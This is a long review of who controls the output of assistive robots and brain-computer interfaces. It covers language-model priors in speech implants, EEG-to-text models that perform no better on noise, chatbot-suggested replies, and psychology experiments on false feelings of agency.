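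Some participants clearly had preferences about the dial setting and acted on them. The setting stayed constant during 128 of the 192 trials but averaged around 0.5 in only about 103, so in at least 25 trials the participant must have chosen another value before starting and kept it. The average was near 1, where the machine chose the whole direction, in about a fifth of all trials, and 0 in about 5%. In 15.6% of trials, the participant noticeably changed the setting during the movement. In the trials where the dial stayed at 0.5, the researchers had chosen the weight.

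Users may take a larger part in setting the weight when the procedure asks them to. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them, and all 17 settled on an arrangement. Collier and colleagues point out that the arrangements users chose did not give the best performance, even though the users had tried the one that did. An engineer who tuned the arm for speed would have overruled their choices. Users set the weight, but the researchers decided which features they could adjust.

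A person's sense of agency over a robot that acts alone can also depend on who set its rules. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated household robots at four levels of autonomy. Their sense of agency depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party had programmed or operated it. A robot that the user had programmed largely preserved the sense of agency even though it acted by itself. The α formula would not capture this difference, because a self-programmed robot and a factory-programmed one can both run at an α of 1. For riskier jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants significantly more strongly preferred robots that prioritised their control.

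### Whose goal it was

In all three recent trials, the experimenters chose the goals. Lee and colleagues paired blocks with crosses at random, Douglas and colleagues assigned the meals, and Collier and colleagues told participants which object to grasp. The controller in the joystick study was also given the target object from the start. Turning the dial to 1 therefore gave the steering to a controller that couldn't choose the wrong goal, which makes a high setting look safer than it would be in a home.

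Researchers have good reason to assign goals, because they can't count errors without knowing the right answer, and a participant who chose freely might say afterwards that they had wanted whatever the robot brought. But a trial with an assigned goal tests only execution. It can show whether the user's signals got the pasta to the table, but not whether the user would have ordered pasta if the robot had offered soup first. Accepting the soup counts as a failure in the laboratory, but at home the user would have approved the robot's choice and nobody would record it.

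One remedy would be to have participants write down what they want before each trial, in a note the robot can't access. The researchers could then compare the note with what the robot brought. They could also vary the order in which the robot offers items to see whether people drop their original choice.

Some trials let users choose. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes five people with motor impairments and a community researcher who used a feeding robot to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. One person also used it at home for ten meals over five days. Users could vary how much the robot did by itself, which helped them recover when something went wrong. To find out whether the robot affected what they chose to eat, researchers would also need to know what the same people choose without it.

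## Speech implants and the words supplied by language models

People who speak through an implant usually choose their own message, whereas participants in the robot trials worked towards goals that an experimenter had set. A speech neuroprosthesis is a BCI that turns brain signals from attempted or imagined speech into text or sound. These signals are often ambiguous, so most of these systems also use a language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is. The model biases the output towards what people commonly say, much as a robot's planning program steers the arm towards a likely object.

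### From brain signals to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively paralyses the body, used at home for many months. He could move his eyes and slightly move his neck, but only people practised in interpreting his speech could understand it. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech.

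When he tried to speak, a computer measured two things at each electrode every 20 milliseconds. It measured how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which is a sign of nearby neurons firing, and how strong the signal was in the frequency range of that firing. A neural network used these 512 numbers to compute, every 80 milliseconds, a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. It also computed probabilities for silence and for a "blank", which meant there was no new sound to add.

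A search program then looked for word sequences that fitted the phoneme probabilities, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. Because it could not check every possible sentence, it kept a limited number of promising sequences and extended them as more sounds came in, a method called beam search. A simple language model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, helped decide which sequences to keep. The leading sequence appeared on his screen while he was still speaking.

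When he stopped, the system processed the whole sentence again with a fuller version of the simple model. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then rescored the remaining candidates, so the finished sentence could differ from the one he had watched appear. With the newer of his two phoneme networks, this last stage typically took 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language models. The large model could choose only among candidates that the search had kept, and these could not include words outside the vocabulary. An earlier version of the system let him spell such words, including some names, letter by letter, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024).

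### Bayes' rule for words

The search and the rescoring combine the brain signal with a language-model prior, which is the probability that a language model gives a word sequence before the system considers any brain signal. The calculation is the one in the two-cup example, with words in place of goals:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the signal if the user were attempting those words, and the second is the prior. The symbol ∝ means that the products still need scaling.

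Suppose a user says "I want to go to the bleach", and the brain signal for the last word favours "bleach" over "beach" by 5 to 1. After "I want to go to the", the language model favours "beach" by 50 to 1. Multiplying the weights gives 5 for "bleach" and 50 for "beach". The system therefore gives "beach" a probability of 50/55, or 91%, and displays it, even though the decoder correctly favoured "bleach".

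The input-swap test shows that what the user tried to say made no difference to the output for this word in this sentence. If the user had attempted "beach" and the signal had favoured it by 5 to 1, the screen would also have shown "beach".

However, the user's next word may be "aisle". If "aisle" is 100 times as likely after "bleach" as after "beach", the products become 500 for "bleach" and 50 for "beach", so "bleach" leads with 91%. This is why the search keeps several candidates. A language model can help recover an unusual word as well as remove it, provided that the rest of the sentence makes the word more likely and the search hasn't already dropped it.

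If the model's odds are accurate, "beach" is also the best guess, because the user will have meant "beach" ten of every eleven times this signal occurs in this context. But the odds come from text that other people wrote. Someone who cleans for a living talks about bleach more than most people do, so the system will more often output "beach" when they meant "bleach".

Engineers can also weight the prior, for example by raising the language model's odds to a power. At a power of 0.5, odds of 50 to 1 for "beach" over "bleach" shrink to about 7 to 1, and "beach" is still more likely, at 59%. At 0.4, they shrink to 4.8 to 1, and "bleach" becomes slightly more likely. The user's brain activity is identical in both cases, so the engineers' choice of power determines the word.

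### One man's home use

Card and colleagues report on the man's use of the system up to 22.6 months after surgery. It ran for 3,801 hours of personal use, including idle time. In that time he communicated 183,060 sentences, or nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He had managed 6.8 words per minute through an interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. He used the implant to talk with his family and friends and to keep a full-time job.

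After each sentence, the participant could correct the text before rating it. The system got 53.3% of the sentences completely right without correction, and he corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right, and the remaining 7.7% as incorrect.

When he attempted sentences shown on a screen, the system reached 99.2% word accuracy. The 53.3% figure counts whole sentences, but that difference explains only part of the gap. His sentences at home averaged 10.7 words. If each word had independently had a 99.2% chance of being right, about 92% of such sentences would have been perfect. Some of the remaining gap arose because he came to prefer mouthing words without voice at home, which tired him less. In prompted tests, this silent speech reached 96.5% accuracy. At that rate, about 68% of his sentences would have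 been perfect. He also used an older, less accurate network for most of the period, and Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speaking rate and topic affected the results.

A man with a speech implant rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct. The sentence is grammatical, with no gap or garbled word to alert a reader, and only he knew which part he had said. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech brain-computer interfaces, warns that strong language models can conceal errors in decoding brain activity by producing plausible continuations. A decoder with no language model would more often have produced nonsense, and a listener would have known to ask again.

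During use, the system also updated the decoder with the sentences that he confirmed as correct. Each had a two-in-three chance of entering the training set, and the system kept the others to check whether an update had helped. The updates kept the decoder accurate as his brain signals drifted, but they also meant that a wrong rating could affect later sentences. Suppose he had attempted to say "bleach", the language model had supplied "beach", and he had marked the sentence correct. If that sentence had entered the training set, the system would have converted the text to phonemes and trained the network to read his brain activity for "bleach" as "beach". The next time he attempted "bleach", the network would have favoured "beach" more strongly, even before the language model was applied.

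He had good reason to prevent this. He knew what the ratings were for, and the researchers had asked him to mark a sentence correct only if it was exactly what he had tried to say, down to the difference between "cat" and "cats". He told them he pressed the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences. They could not check this independently, since nobody else knew what he had meant.

How much he could use the implant depended on who the trial allowed to connect it, which was not his decision. For the first 281 days after surgery, a researcher had to connect the equipment, and he used it for an average of 3.7 hours a day, in two to four sessions a week. After an amendment allowed his carers to connect it, the average rose to 9.5 hours a day, and he used it on 364 of the next 397 days. The decoder's accuracy would have been little help to him on days when nobody was allowed to switch it on.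 Other implant users have lost their devices when a manufacturer withdrew support.

### How much of the text comes from the brain

Researchers can estimate what a language model contributes to a speech implant by removing it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) cites a 2021 implant study in which the language model cut the typical word error rate by 35 percentage points. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a newer comparison of three methods on the same recordings of attempted speech. A system that produced text and then had a large language model rescore it had a word error rate of 20.6%. The rate was 47.2% for *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026), which goes from phonemes to sound without producing text, and 105.4% for a method that predicted units of sound directly. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) The methods also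 differ in other ways, and a speech-recognition program did the scoring, so the gap of about 27 points between the first two is only a rough estimate of what the language model added.

A speech decoder without a separate language model may still favor likely words. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) reports that a network can meaningfully decode implant recordings into letters with no language model at the time of use. But any network trained on sentences can learn which words are common. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, observed this in a decoder. When they trained it only to match a language model's representations of words, it scored above chance on a recording of all zeros, because it defaulted to frequent words. Training it to match the sounds as well removed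 the effect.

Their main experiment varied the language model's weight. They recorded 13 trained musicians with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, while the musicians listened to or imagined two poems. For each word, the program used the brain signal to pick a handful of candidates, then ranked them by a weighted average of a brain score and a language-model score, where α is the language model's share.

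The signal was much weaker for imagined speech. Using brain data alone, the decoder's first choice was the right word 14% of the time for heard speech and 7% for imagined speech, compared with about 4% for decoders trained on mismatched data. The most accurate α was between 0 and 1 for both kinds of speech, but higher for imagined speech. The brain score alone ranked the candidates better than the language model alone for heard speech, but worse for imagined speech.

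Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that future speech BCIs should rely more on linguistic context when the neural evidence is uncertain. This is confidence-based arbitration applied to words, and it will usually reduce errors. It also gives the least control to the people whose signals are hardest to read, who may have no other way to object. The test was narrow, using two poems and a closed list of words, and the best α does not measure how often the prior overrode the neural signal. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the signal's first choice with the final output, word by word, in sentences where they know what the person meant.

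In the extreme case, the brain signal contributes nothing to the words a system produces. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined programs that supposedly translate electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of brain activity made through the scalp, into the sentences a person is reading. They trained three language models on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. With one widely used model, a standard score for word overlap with the correct sentence was 39.3 for EEG and 39.7 for random numbers.

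Both scores were high because the evaluation used teacher forcing, in which the model was given the correct preceding words and had to predict only the next one. Without teacher forcing, the scores fell to 13.7 and 14.2, and the models often began their output with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For one sentence from a film review, the model that received real EEG wrote that a man had been elected to the US House of Representatives in 1946.

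The person wearing the cap had no control over that fluent sentence by the test of difference-making, because random numbers did just as well. A reader who saw only the sentence might still have credited it to the person. Speech implants are far from this extreme. In the prompted sessions, the man with ALS attempted sentences that the decoder had not been given, and no language model could have guessed them with 99.2% accuracy.

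According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up by Jo's group recommended that researchers always report a noise baseline and test without supplied words. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models on the same reading data and still could not distinguish EEG from noise. They attributed this to the data, in which nobody had read the same sentence on different days, and recorded new data from people who read sentences and silently recalled them, repeating each one 4 or 16 times. On these recordings, the correlation between the models' output and a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning was between 0.09 and 0.17 when the input was EEG, and at most 0.07 when it was noise. EEG therefore carries some information about the sentence, but this result comes from repeated sentences and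 is far from a translation of new ones.

Judging models by fluency or word overlap can even favor the worse one. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a comparison in which the model with the highest word overlap did no better than chance when its text was used to identify the right sentence among 24. Another model with less overlap identified the right sentence 16% of the time, four times the chance rate.

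The results are better for people who type while a scanner records them. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 61% word accuracy across nine volunteers, using MEG and a large language model that Meta fine-tuned on brain data. Other non-invasive methods had reached 8%. Because the same model processes both the brain data and the context, the 61% doesn't show how many of the words it could have supplied from context alone. Running the model on noise, or on the recording of a different sentence, would show this.

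### Giving the language model less or more to do

Designers can skip the text stage and turn brain activity directly into a voice. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), by Wairagkar and colleagues, describes such a system in the same man with ALS. He heard the synthetic voice as he tried to speak, could change its intonation and could sing short melodies. Naddaf (2025), in *Scientific American*, adds that he could stress different words in the same sentence, and that the system had no fixed vocabulary, so he could produce interjections and made-up words. A program that chooses from 125,000 dictionary words can output "hmm" only if the list includes it.

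The voice was harder to understand than the text. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports a word error rate of 43.75% for people who listened to it, though a 2026 successor reached 5.24% in offline tests. With text, the man could read a sentence before the computer spoke it, but a word from the instant voice has already been spoken when he hears it. With the instant voice, the brain signal affects the output more and the user has less chance to veto it, as in ordinary speech.

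Another design lets people imagine speaking instead of attempting it, which is less tiring. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from four people with implants and found that imagining words produces a weaker version of the activity seen when people attempt to say them. Three of them imagined sentences and saw the decoded text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, 14% to 33% of the words were wrong. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, the error rate was 26% to 54%.

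The similarity between attempted and imagined speech creates a risk that a device will broadcast speech the user meant to keep private. Decoders trained only on attempted speech could also decode imagined sentences better than chance. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to use words, and the numbers that the decoder produced rose as the count went on. The language model in this test contained only numbers, so the output was certain to be numbers. But the model did not favour counting order, so the upward trend had to come from the brain.

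When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they were unsure whether they matched what participants had been thinking. This was wise, because a system built to find likely English in noisy signals will sometimes find it where there is none, and readers would have taken the result for a private thought.

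They also tested two safeguards. A decoder for attempted speech can learn to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked in tests on recordings. For a device that decodes imagined speech, they used a password that the user imagines saying. The system stays locked until it detects the password, and in one participant it correctly identified whether she had imagined the password 98.75% of the time. The password lets the user decide when the device decodes imagined speech, but once the device is unlocked, the password doesn't distinguish a sentence meant for others from a stray thought.

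Chatbots that draft whole replies do far more of the work. In 2024 Synchron, a company that threads its implant into the brain through a blood vessel, announced a chat feature, built on OpenAI's models, that offers users a choice of replies. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and an implant from Neuralink, described a similar program in 2025. It uses the chatbot Grok to listen to a conversation and propose replies, which a copy of his former voice can speak. *MIT Technology Review* reported that when a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the program's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, a joke he liked but had not thought of himself.

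The implant's decoder may work perfectly here, because it only has to move a cursor to one of the suggested replies. If there are three, the choice supplies at most 1.6 bits of information. A user who already had a reply in mind and finds it on the list is directing the program. A user who had nothing in mind and picks the funniest option is approving the program's suggestion, and might have taken a different position if the list had been different, since experiments have found that writing suggestions can shift people's opinions. Smith benefits because the program keeps him in conversations that would otherwise move on without him. The friend he is talking to hears Smith's own voice either way, and can't tell whether he directed the program or approved its suggestion.

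### Whose words they are

In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) ask designers to give users control over when the decoder is active, what it decodes and how it expresses the message. Each of the designs above protects one of these kinds of control without guaranteeing the other two. The password protects control over when the decoder is active, the correction screen protects control over what it decodes, and the instant voice protects control over how it expresses the message.

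The philosophers Maslen and Rainey argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (2021) that automation matters more in speech than in movement. Someone who uses a robotic arm to pick up a cup mainly wants the cup and can let the machine choose the arm's path. A speaker cares about the choice of words, because it is a large part of what the speaker is doing. "I'm afraid I can't come" and "I'm not coming" give the same information, and swapping them might count as a small error in a language model, but they will affect a friend differently.

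They also separate responsibility for an utterance, which depends on the user's part in producing the words, from ownership of it, which depends on whether the words represent the user. Speech can therefore be voluntary without being authentic. Smith deliberately released the line about the carrots, so he is responsible for it, whether or not it is the sort of thing he would have said. Conversely, if an implant leaks an insult the user only imagined, the words may express exactly what the user thinks, though the user never chose to say them.

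A natural reply is that the words become the user's own once the user has checked them. People often sign letters that someone else drafted, and a letter is theirs if they have read it and could have changed it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether "beach" came from the brain or the language model, as long as the user saw it and let it stand.

In the home-use data, the man with ALS corrected about 28% of the sentences that were not right at once. Roughly a third of all his sentences, some 62,000, kept at least one error that he had noticed. When he corrected a sentence, he changed an average of 1.3 words, so he was mostly repairing sentences that were nearly right. Some of the uncorrected sentences will not have needed repair, because the listener understood or because he said the sentence again. By rating a sentence less than correct, he had in a sense disowned part of it, but a person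 across the room who had already read the screen might not have seen the rating.

Correcting is also slower than speaking. He pressed on-screen buttons by looking at them for between half a second and a second, so spelling a six-letter word would take at least 3 to 6 seconds. At 56 words per minute, he could say a word in about one second. In conversation, a few seconds is long enough for someone else to start talking. It therefore makes sense to fix only the errors that matter, as most people do with typing mistakes. But then the language model determines the small choices of wording, which Maslen and Rainey think a speaker most needs to control.

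The argument that users can veto the model's words is stronger for some designs than for others. It works well for a single wrong word in a sentence that the user composed, since the user knows what should be there. When the model drafts a whole reply, the user may have had no earlier intention to check it against, and so can judge only whether it is acceptable. Rejecting a draft also takes more effort, because the user may then have to write a reply from scratch with a cursor. If that takes a minute and the conversation allows five seconds, the user mostly cannot use the veto in practice.

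Checking also works only if the user notices the change. The ratings can't show whether the man did, because a sentence with a substitution he overlooked would have been recorded as correct. Researchers could measure this in prompted sessions, where they know the intended words, by replacing a few words with likely alternatives and counting how many replacements he catches. He would have to agree to this beforehand, and they would have to keep the altered sentences out of the training data.

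## Experiments on mistaken feelings of control

When the man with ALS rated a sentence, he compared the words on the screen with the words he had tried to say. People make similar comparisons, mostly without noticing, whenever they feel that an action was their own. Psychologists have studied this feeling by deceiving people about what caused an event. In these experiments, some people felt that they had caused things they had no part in, and others felt that something else had made a choice they made themselves.

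### Two accounts of the sense of agency

In the comparator model, the feeling of agency is a by-product of how the brain controls movement. Someone who reaches for a light switch starts with a desired state, the finger on the switch. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it, the efference copy, to predict where the arm will go and what the movement will look and feel like. *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (Van Acken, 2012) describes a version with three comparisons. The first compares the desired state with the actual state to correct errors. The second compares the desired state with the predicted one, and a match gives a feeling of being in control. The third compares the predicted sensations with the actual ones, and a match marks them as self-caused. If somebody else pushes the arm to the switch, the brain has no prediction to match the sensations,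 so the person does not feel that they did it.

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), proposed that people infer their own agency the way they infer any other cause. They ask the reader to imagine thinking, on a windless day, that a certain tree branch is about to move. The branch then moves, and the same thing happens again. Most people would begin to feel that they were moving the branch. They would not feel this if the branch had moved before the thought, if something else had moved instead, or if they could see a lumberjack working on the tree. The thought therefore has to come shortly before the event (priority), fit it (consistency) and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). According to Wegner and Wheatley, people infer that they control their own arms and legs in the same way.

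The comparator model and Wegner's theory each have difficulty explaining some of the evidence. In an experiment by Wegner and others, people kept still while another person's arms moved where their own would have been. They felt some agency over those arms if they had heard matching instructions beforehand. This is difficult for the comparator model to explain, because they had sent no command to compare with the result. Van Acken reports an objection to Wegner's theory by the philosopher Glenn Carruthers, that young children have an intact sense of agency before they can infer that their thoughts cause their actions. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* concludes that a full explanation needs both accounts. Van Acken follows other researchers in separating an immediate feeling of agency, which the comparator model explains, from a considered judgement of agency, which Wegner's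 theory explains. Questionnaires mostly measure the judgement rather than the feeling.

### The shared pointer

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority condition on 51 students. Each student sat across a table from someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. Both rested their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a pointer in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. About every 30 seconds, music in the student's headphones signaled the time to stop. The student then marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

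On each trial the student also heard a word, such as "swan", supposedly as a distraction. On four of the trials, the accomplice had secret instructions to steer the pointer to a particular object, a different one each time, and stop there. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before this forced stop, or 1 second after it. Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52, compared with 56 for the stops the accomplice left to them. As the theory predicts, they claimed more intention when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than at the other two times.

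The similarity of the two averages is less striking than it looks, because even the students' own free stops averaged only 56. Sharing the board seems to have left them unsure about every stop. The timing effect was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the data were incomplete because the researchers dropped trials in which the accomplice failed to force the stop. That left between 27 and 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students had ratings at all four intervals.

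The students might also have helped to steer towards the named object. Wegner and Wheatley checked this on the free stops. The pointer landed on average 7.6 cm from an object when the student had just heard it named, and 7.8 cm from it when the word named something not in the picture. The difference was not significant, so the words alone did not draw people to the objects. But many students said afterwards that they had searched the picture for whatever they heard. A student who had just found the swan when the pointer stopped on it may well have been content to stop there. A high score from that student would be a roughly accurate report of wanting the stop, even though the student had not caused it. The two ends of the scale also roughly match the difference between ratifying and directing, and the students placed stops they had not made about halfway between them.

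Later work using a different method supports the general idea. According to van Acken's summary, Aarts, Custers and Wegner found that people felt more strongly that they had caused an effect when the researchers had made them think of it just before they acted, whether or not they had actually caused it.

Wegner and Valerie Fuller produced the opposite error. They asked students to sense the "unconscious muscle movements" of a partner whose fingers lay on top of theirs, and to press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf to answer easy questions. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly. They must have used their own knowledge, because the partner heard none of the questions, yet they credited the partner with 37% of the influence. The experiment imitated facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which helpers supported the hands of people with communication disorders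 at a keyboard and sincerely believed that their clients were doing the typing, when the helpers were doing it themselves. Someone who believes that an implant can read deep preferences could similarly credit it with their own answers.

### Machines that read nothing

A brain-computer interface suits this kind of deception because users expect it to respond to their thoughts. Lynn, Berger and colleagues (2010), in *Mind control?*, used a fake interface to test whether people would come to believe they had intentions they never had. Participants reported more intentions to move a line on a screen when the line moved often.

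Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, projected a virtual hand onto a table between the real hands of 36 people wearing electrode caps. They told the participants that the computer would close the virtual hand when it detected them imagining the hand closing. But the caps were not connected to anything, and the hand closed at random on 80% of the trials. Twenty-nine participants agreed, most of them strongly, that they had controlled the hand, and seven did not.

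Participants' reactions depended on what they believed about the machine as well as what they saw. In the first and last blocks, the researchers told participants that the interface was off and asked them to keep imagining the movement while the hand closed as before. At intervals, the hand's fingers appeared to break with a cracking sound. The electrical response of the participants' skin, a sign of alarm, was much stronger when they believed they were controlling the hand.

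The procedure also kept participants from discovering that they did not control the virtual hand. They had to imagine the hand closing whenever it was its turn, so its movement always followed a matching thought. If a participant had imagined nothing, the hand would still have had an 80% chance of closing, and a 99% chance of closing at least once in three such attempts. Users can run this kind of input-swap test on themselves, but it helps only those who suspect that a test is needed.

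The number of people fooled by such a machine varies with the set-up. In *Visually evoked responses are enhanced when engaging in a video game*, 19 of 38 people believed throughout that their brain activity was steering a car in a racing game that the researchers had recorded in advance. Van Acken's participants watched a virtual hand make preprogrammed gestures and gave higher agency ratings than Wegner's participants had given for another person's arms. Van Acken had predicted this because he expected people to see an interface as a tool and not as a second actor, which would leave no visible rival for control. However, a comparison between two separate experiments is weak support for that explanation.

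Designers can use the same effect for good reasons. In *Who Willed It?*, Hougaard, Rossau and colleagues (2021) added fabricated inputs to brain-controlled games for stroke rehabilitation to make them less frustrating. People's sense of control depended more on how often they tried to give a command than on the proportion of good outcomes, and it also changed with the delay between an attempt and the fabricated input. Patients may benefit if they persevere because the game seems to respond, but their reports of being in control then give the therapist little evidence of whether the decoder works.

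Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University reversed the deception. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes how they put people into a mock brain scanner and asked them to think of any two-digit number. The researchers said that the scanner would read the number in one task and put a number into the participant's mind in the other. Each time, the researcher appeared to write down the scanner's number before the participant said the number aloud, but he actually wrote it just afterward, probably with a pencil tip hidden on his thumb.

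Participants chose a number freely in both tasks, but in the second they felt less control over the choice and took longer to make it. Some described a force, or a voice that dragged them away from the number they already had in mind. A second experiment gave the same result. The researchers excluded the few people who doubted the machine, so the findings apply to those who believed in it. A failed prediction of movement does not easily explain the result, because participants moved only to press a button after choosing, and the outcome matched the thought in both tasks. The tasks differed in whether participants believed that the number had another possible cause.

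### Explaining a choice one did not make

Related experiments test whether people recognise their own choices afterwards. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph and asked why they had picked it. People missed most of the switches and readily gave reasons, some of which mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

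In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) convinced 59 people that a sham device could detect their deep-seated attitudes. The device then gave them random feedback that their brain had either a positive or a negative attitude towards charity. About 80% of each group offered reasons for having that attitude. Participants' stated attitudes moved in the direction of the feedback, but the amount they donated did not change.

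The origination test depends on a person remembering what they wanted before the machine made its proposal. These results suggest that a user who is asked "Did you want this?" may base their answer on the proposal and give fluent reasons for it. However, the evidence concerns judgements that people don't hold firmly. Few people have a firm opinion of a stranger's face, and nobody knows their brain's hidden attitude to charity. People would probably notice if they got something clearly different from what they had asked for, such as soup instead of tea. The unchanged donations also suggest that a new explanation doesn't always change what someone does.

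### An implant that moves the user's own hand

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied the feeling of control in a man with tetraplegia who had used a brain implant for two years. A grid of 96 electrodes in his motor cortex recorded activity as he tried to open or close his hand or to bend or extend his thumb. A decoder identified the attempted movement, and electrodes on his forearm stimulated the muscles to produce it. He also saw a virtual arm over his own, which was hidden.

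The researchers told him which movement to attempt. When the decoder identified it correctly, the system carried out that movement in half the trials and the opposite movement in the other half. After each trial, he answered whether he had been in control. When only the virtual arm showed the movement, he said yes in 94% of matching trials and 5% of reversed ones. When only the muscle stimulation produced it, the figures were 98% and 9%. The third experiment used both, and sometimes they conflicted. He said yes 69% of the time when his own hand moved correctly and the virtual hand did the opposite, and 52% of the time when the virtual hand was right and his own was wrong. His answers therefore depended somewhat more on what he felt in his arm than on what he saw.

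His "no" on the reversed trials was sensible, but his signals still affected the outcome. If he had tried to close his hand on a trial where the system reversed "open", the hand would have opened. He still could not use his commands to get what he wanted, because he didn't know when a reversal would come. His feeling of control depended on whether the result matched what he had tried to do.

The stimulation also affected the decoder. Its confidence in the movement he had attempted rose when his muscles made that movement, but fell when they made the opposite one, and its output then began to shift toward the opposite movement. Serino and colleagues found that, after the hand moved, activity in his motor cortex resembled the actual movement more closely than the intended one. A controller that kept reading his cortex during the movement could therefore treat a movement it had caused as the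 one he intended. The same feedback loop occurs when a robot counts its own motion as evidence of the user's goal, except that here it runs through the user's brain.

The result comes from one highly trained man, who had some feeling left in his arm and may have learned which skin sensations went with which movement. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) studied healthy people in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*. Participants felt less agency when they had poorer control of a robotic hand, but the lack of bodily feedback did not appear to matter. The two findings are compatible if people use bodily sensations when they have them and rely on vision when they don't. In *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) studied whether vibration could supply the missing sensations,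 and found brain activity of the kind that accompanies a feeling of agency.

Serino's group later returned to the trials in which sight and touch conflicted. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) found that the man's answer depended partly on a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second. He was more likely to say that he had been in control if the rhythm was at one point in its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved, and less likely if it was at the opposite point. In healthy people wearing an electrode cap, rhythms before the movement also correlated with agency ratings. So when the evidence is mixed, the state of the brain before an event can affect whether the event feels like one's own.

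### Judging agency by the clock

Because people's answers are so easy to influence, psychologists have looked for a way to measure the feeling of control without asking about it. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described one in 2002. People who press a key and hear a tone a moment later judge the two events to be closer together in time than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger twitch instead, the events seem further apart than they were. This shortening of the perceived interval for voluntary actions is called intentional binding, and Collier and colleagues describe it as a way to study the feeling of agency separately from the judgement of agency.

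Bertoni and colleagues used a related measure. The man with the implant watched a dot go round a clock face and reported where it was when his hand moved. He placed the movement a median of 498 milliseconds too early when his own attempt had triggered it, compared with 384 milliseconds when the system moved his hand at a random moment. The difference was significant (p = 0.033), but there was no such difference in his timing of a sound that followed the movement.

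Psychologists disagree about what such shifts measure. Some think they measure agency independently of what people believe or want to report. Others think they reflect the perception that one event caused the other, in which case the interval should also seem shorter when a person watches a machine press the key. Bertoni and colleagues assumed the first view when they counted the trials in which the man perceived his movement early as trials of high agency. The same rhythm before the movement separated early from late trials here and "yes" from "no" answers in the other experiment, which gives the assumption some support, though from a single person. Even if the assumption is right, binding measures a feeling of agency and can't show whether the feeling is correct.

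### Why help sometimes raises felt agency and sometimes lowers it

Kasahara and colleagues (2019) used electrical muscle stimulation to make people react faster than they could on their own. If the stimulation came only slightly before the person's own reaction would have, people gained speed and still felt that they had acted. Inoue and colleagues (2017) gave people hidden computer help with a continuous control task, and people credited the improvement to themselves even when they knew about the help. By contrast, Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that people in a flight simulator felt less in control as the autopilot took over more of the task.

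Evans and colleagues found that people using a brain-controlled cursor felt less agency when the cursor departed from the decoder's reading of their brain activity. But when the departure corrected a poorly controlled movement, their sense of agency could stay high or even rise.

The comparator model can explain both effects. The user predicts where the cursor will go but has no access to the decoder's noisy estimate, so a correction can bring the result closer to the prediction. With a joystick, the movement is already close to the prediction, and felt agency fell when Collier and colleagues gave the machine a larger share of the steering. Help preserves felt agency when it produces the result the user was aiming for, and reduces it when the user can see or feel that the machine has departed from the command. Under Wegner's exclusivity condition, a machine known to have aims of its own can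 reduce the feeling even when the result is right.

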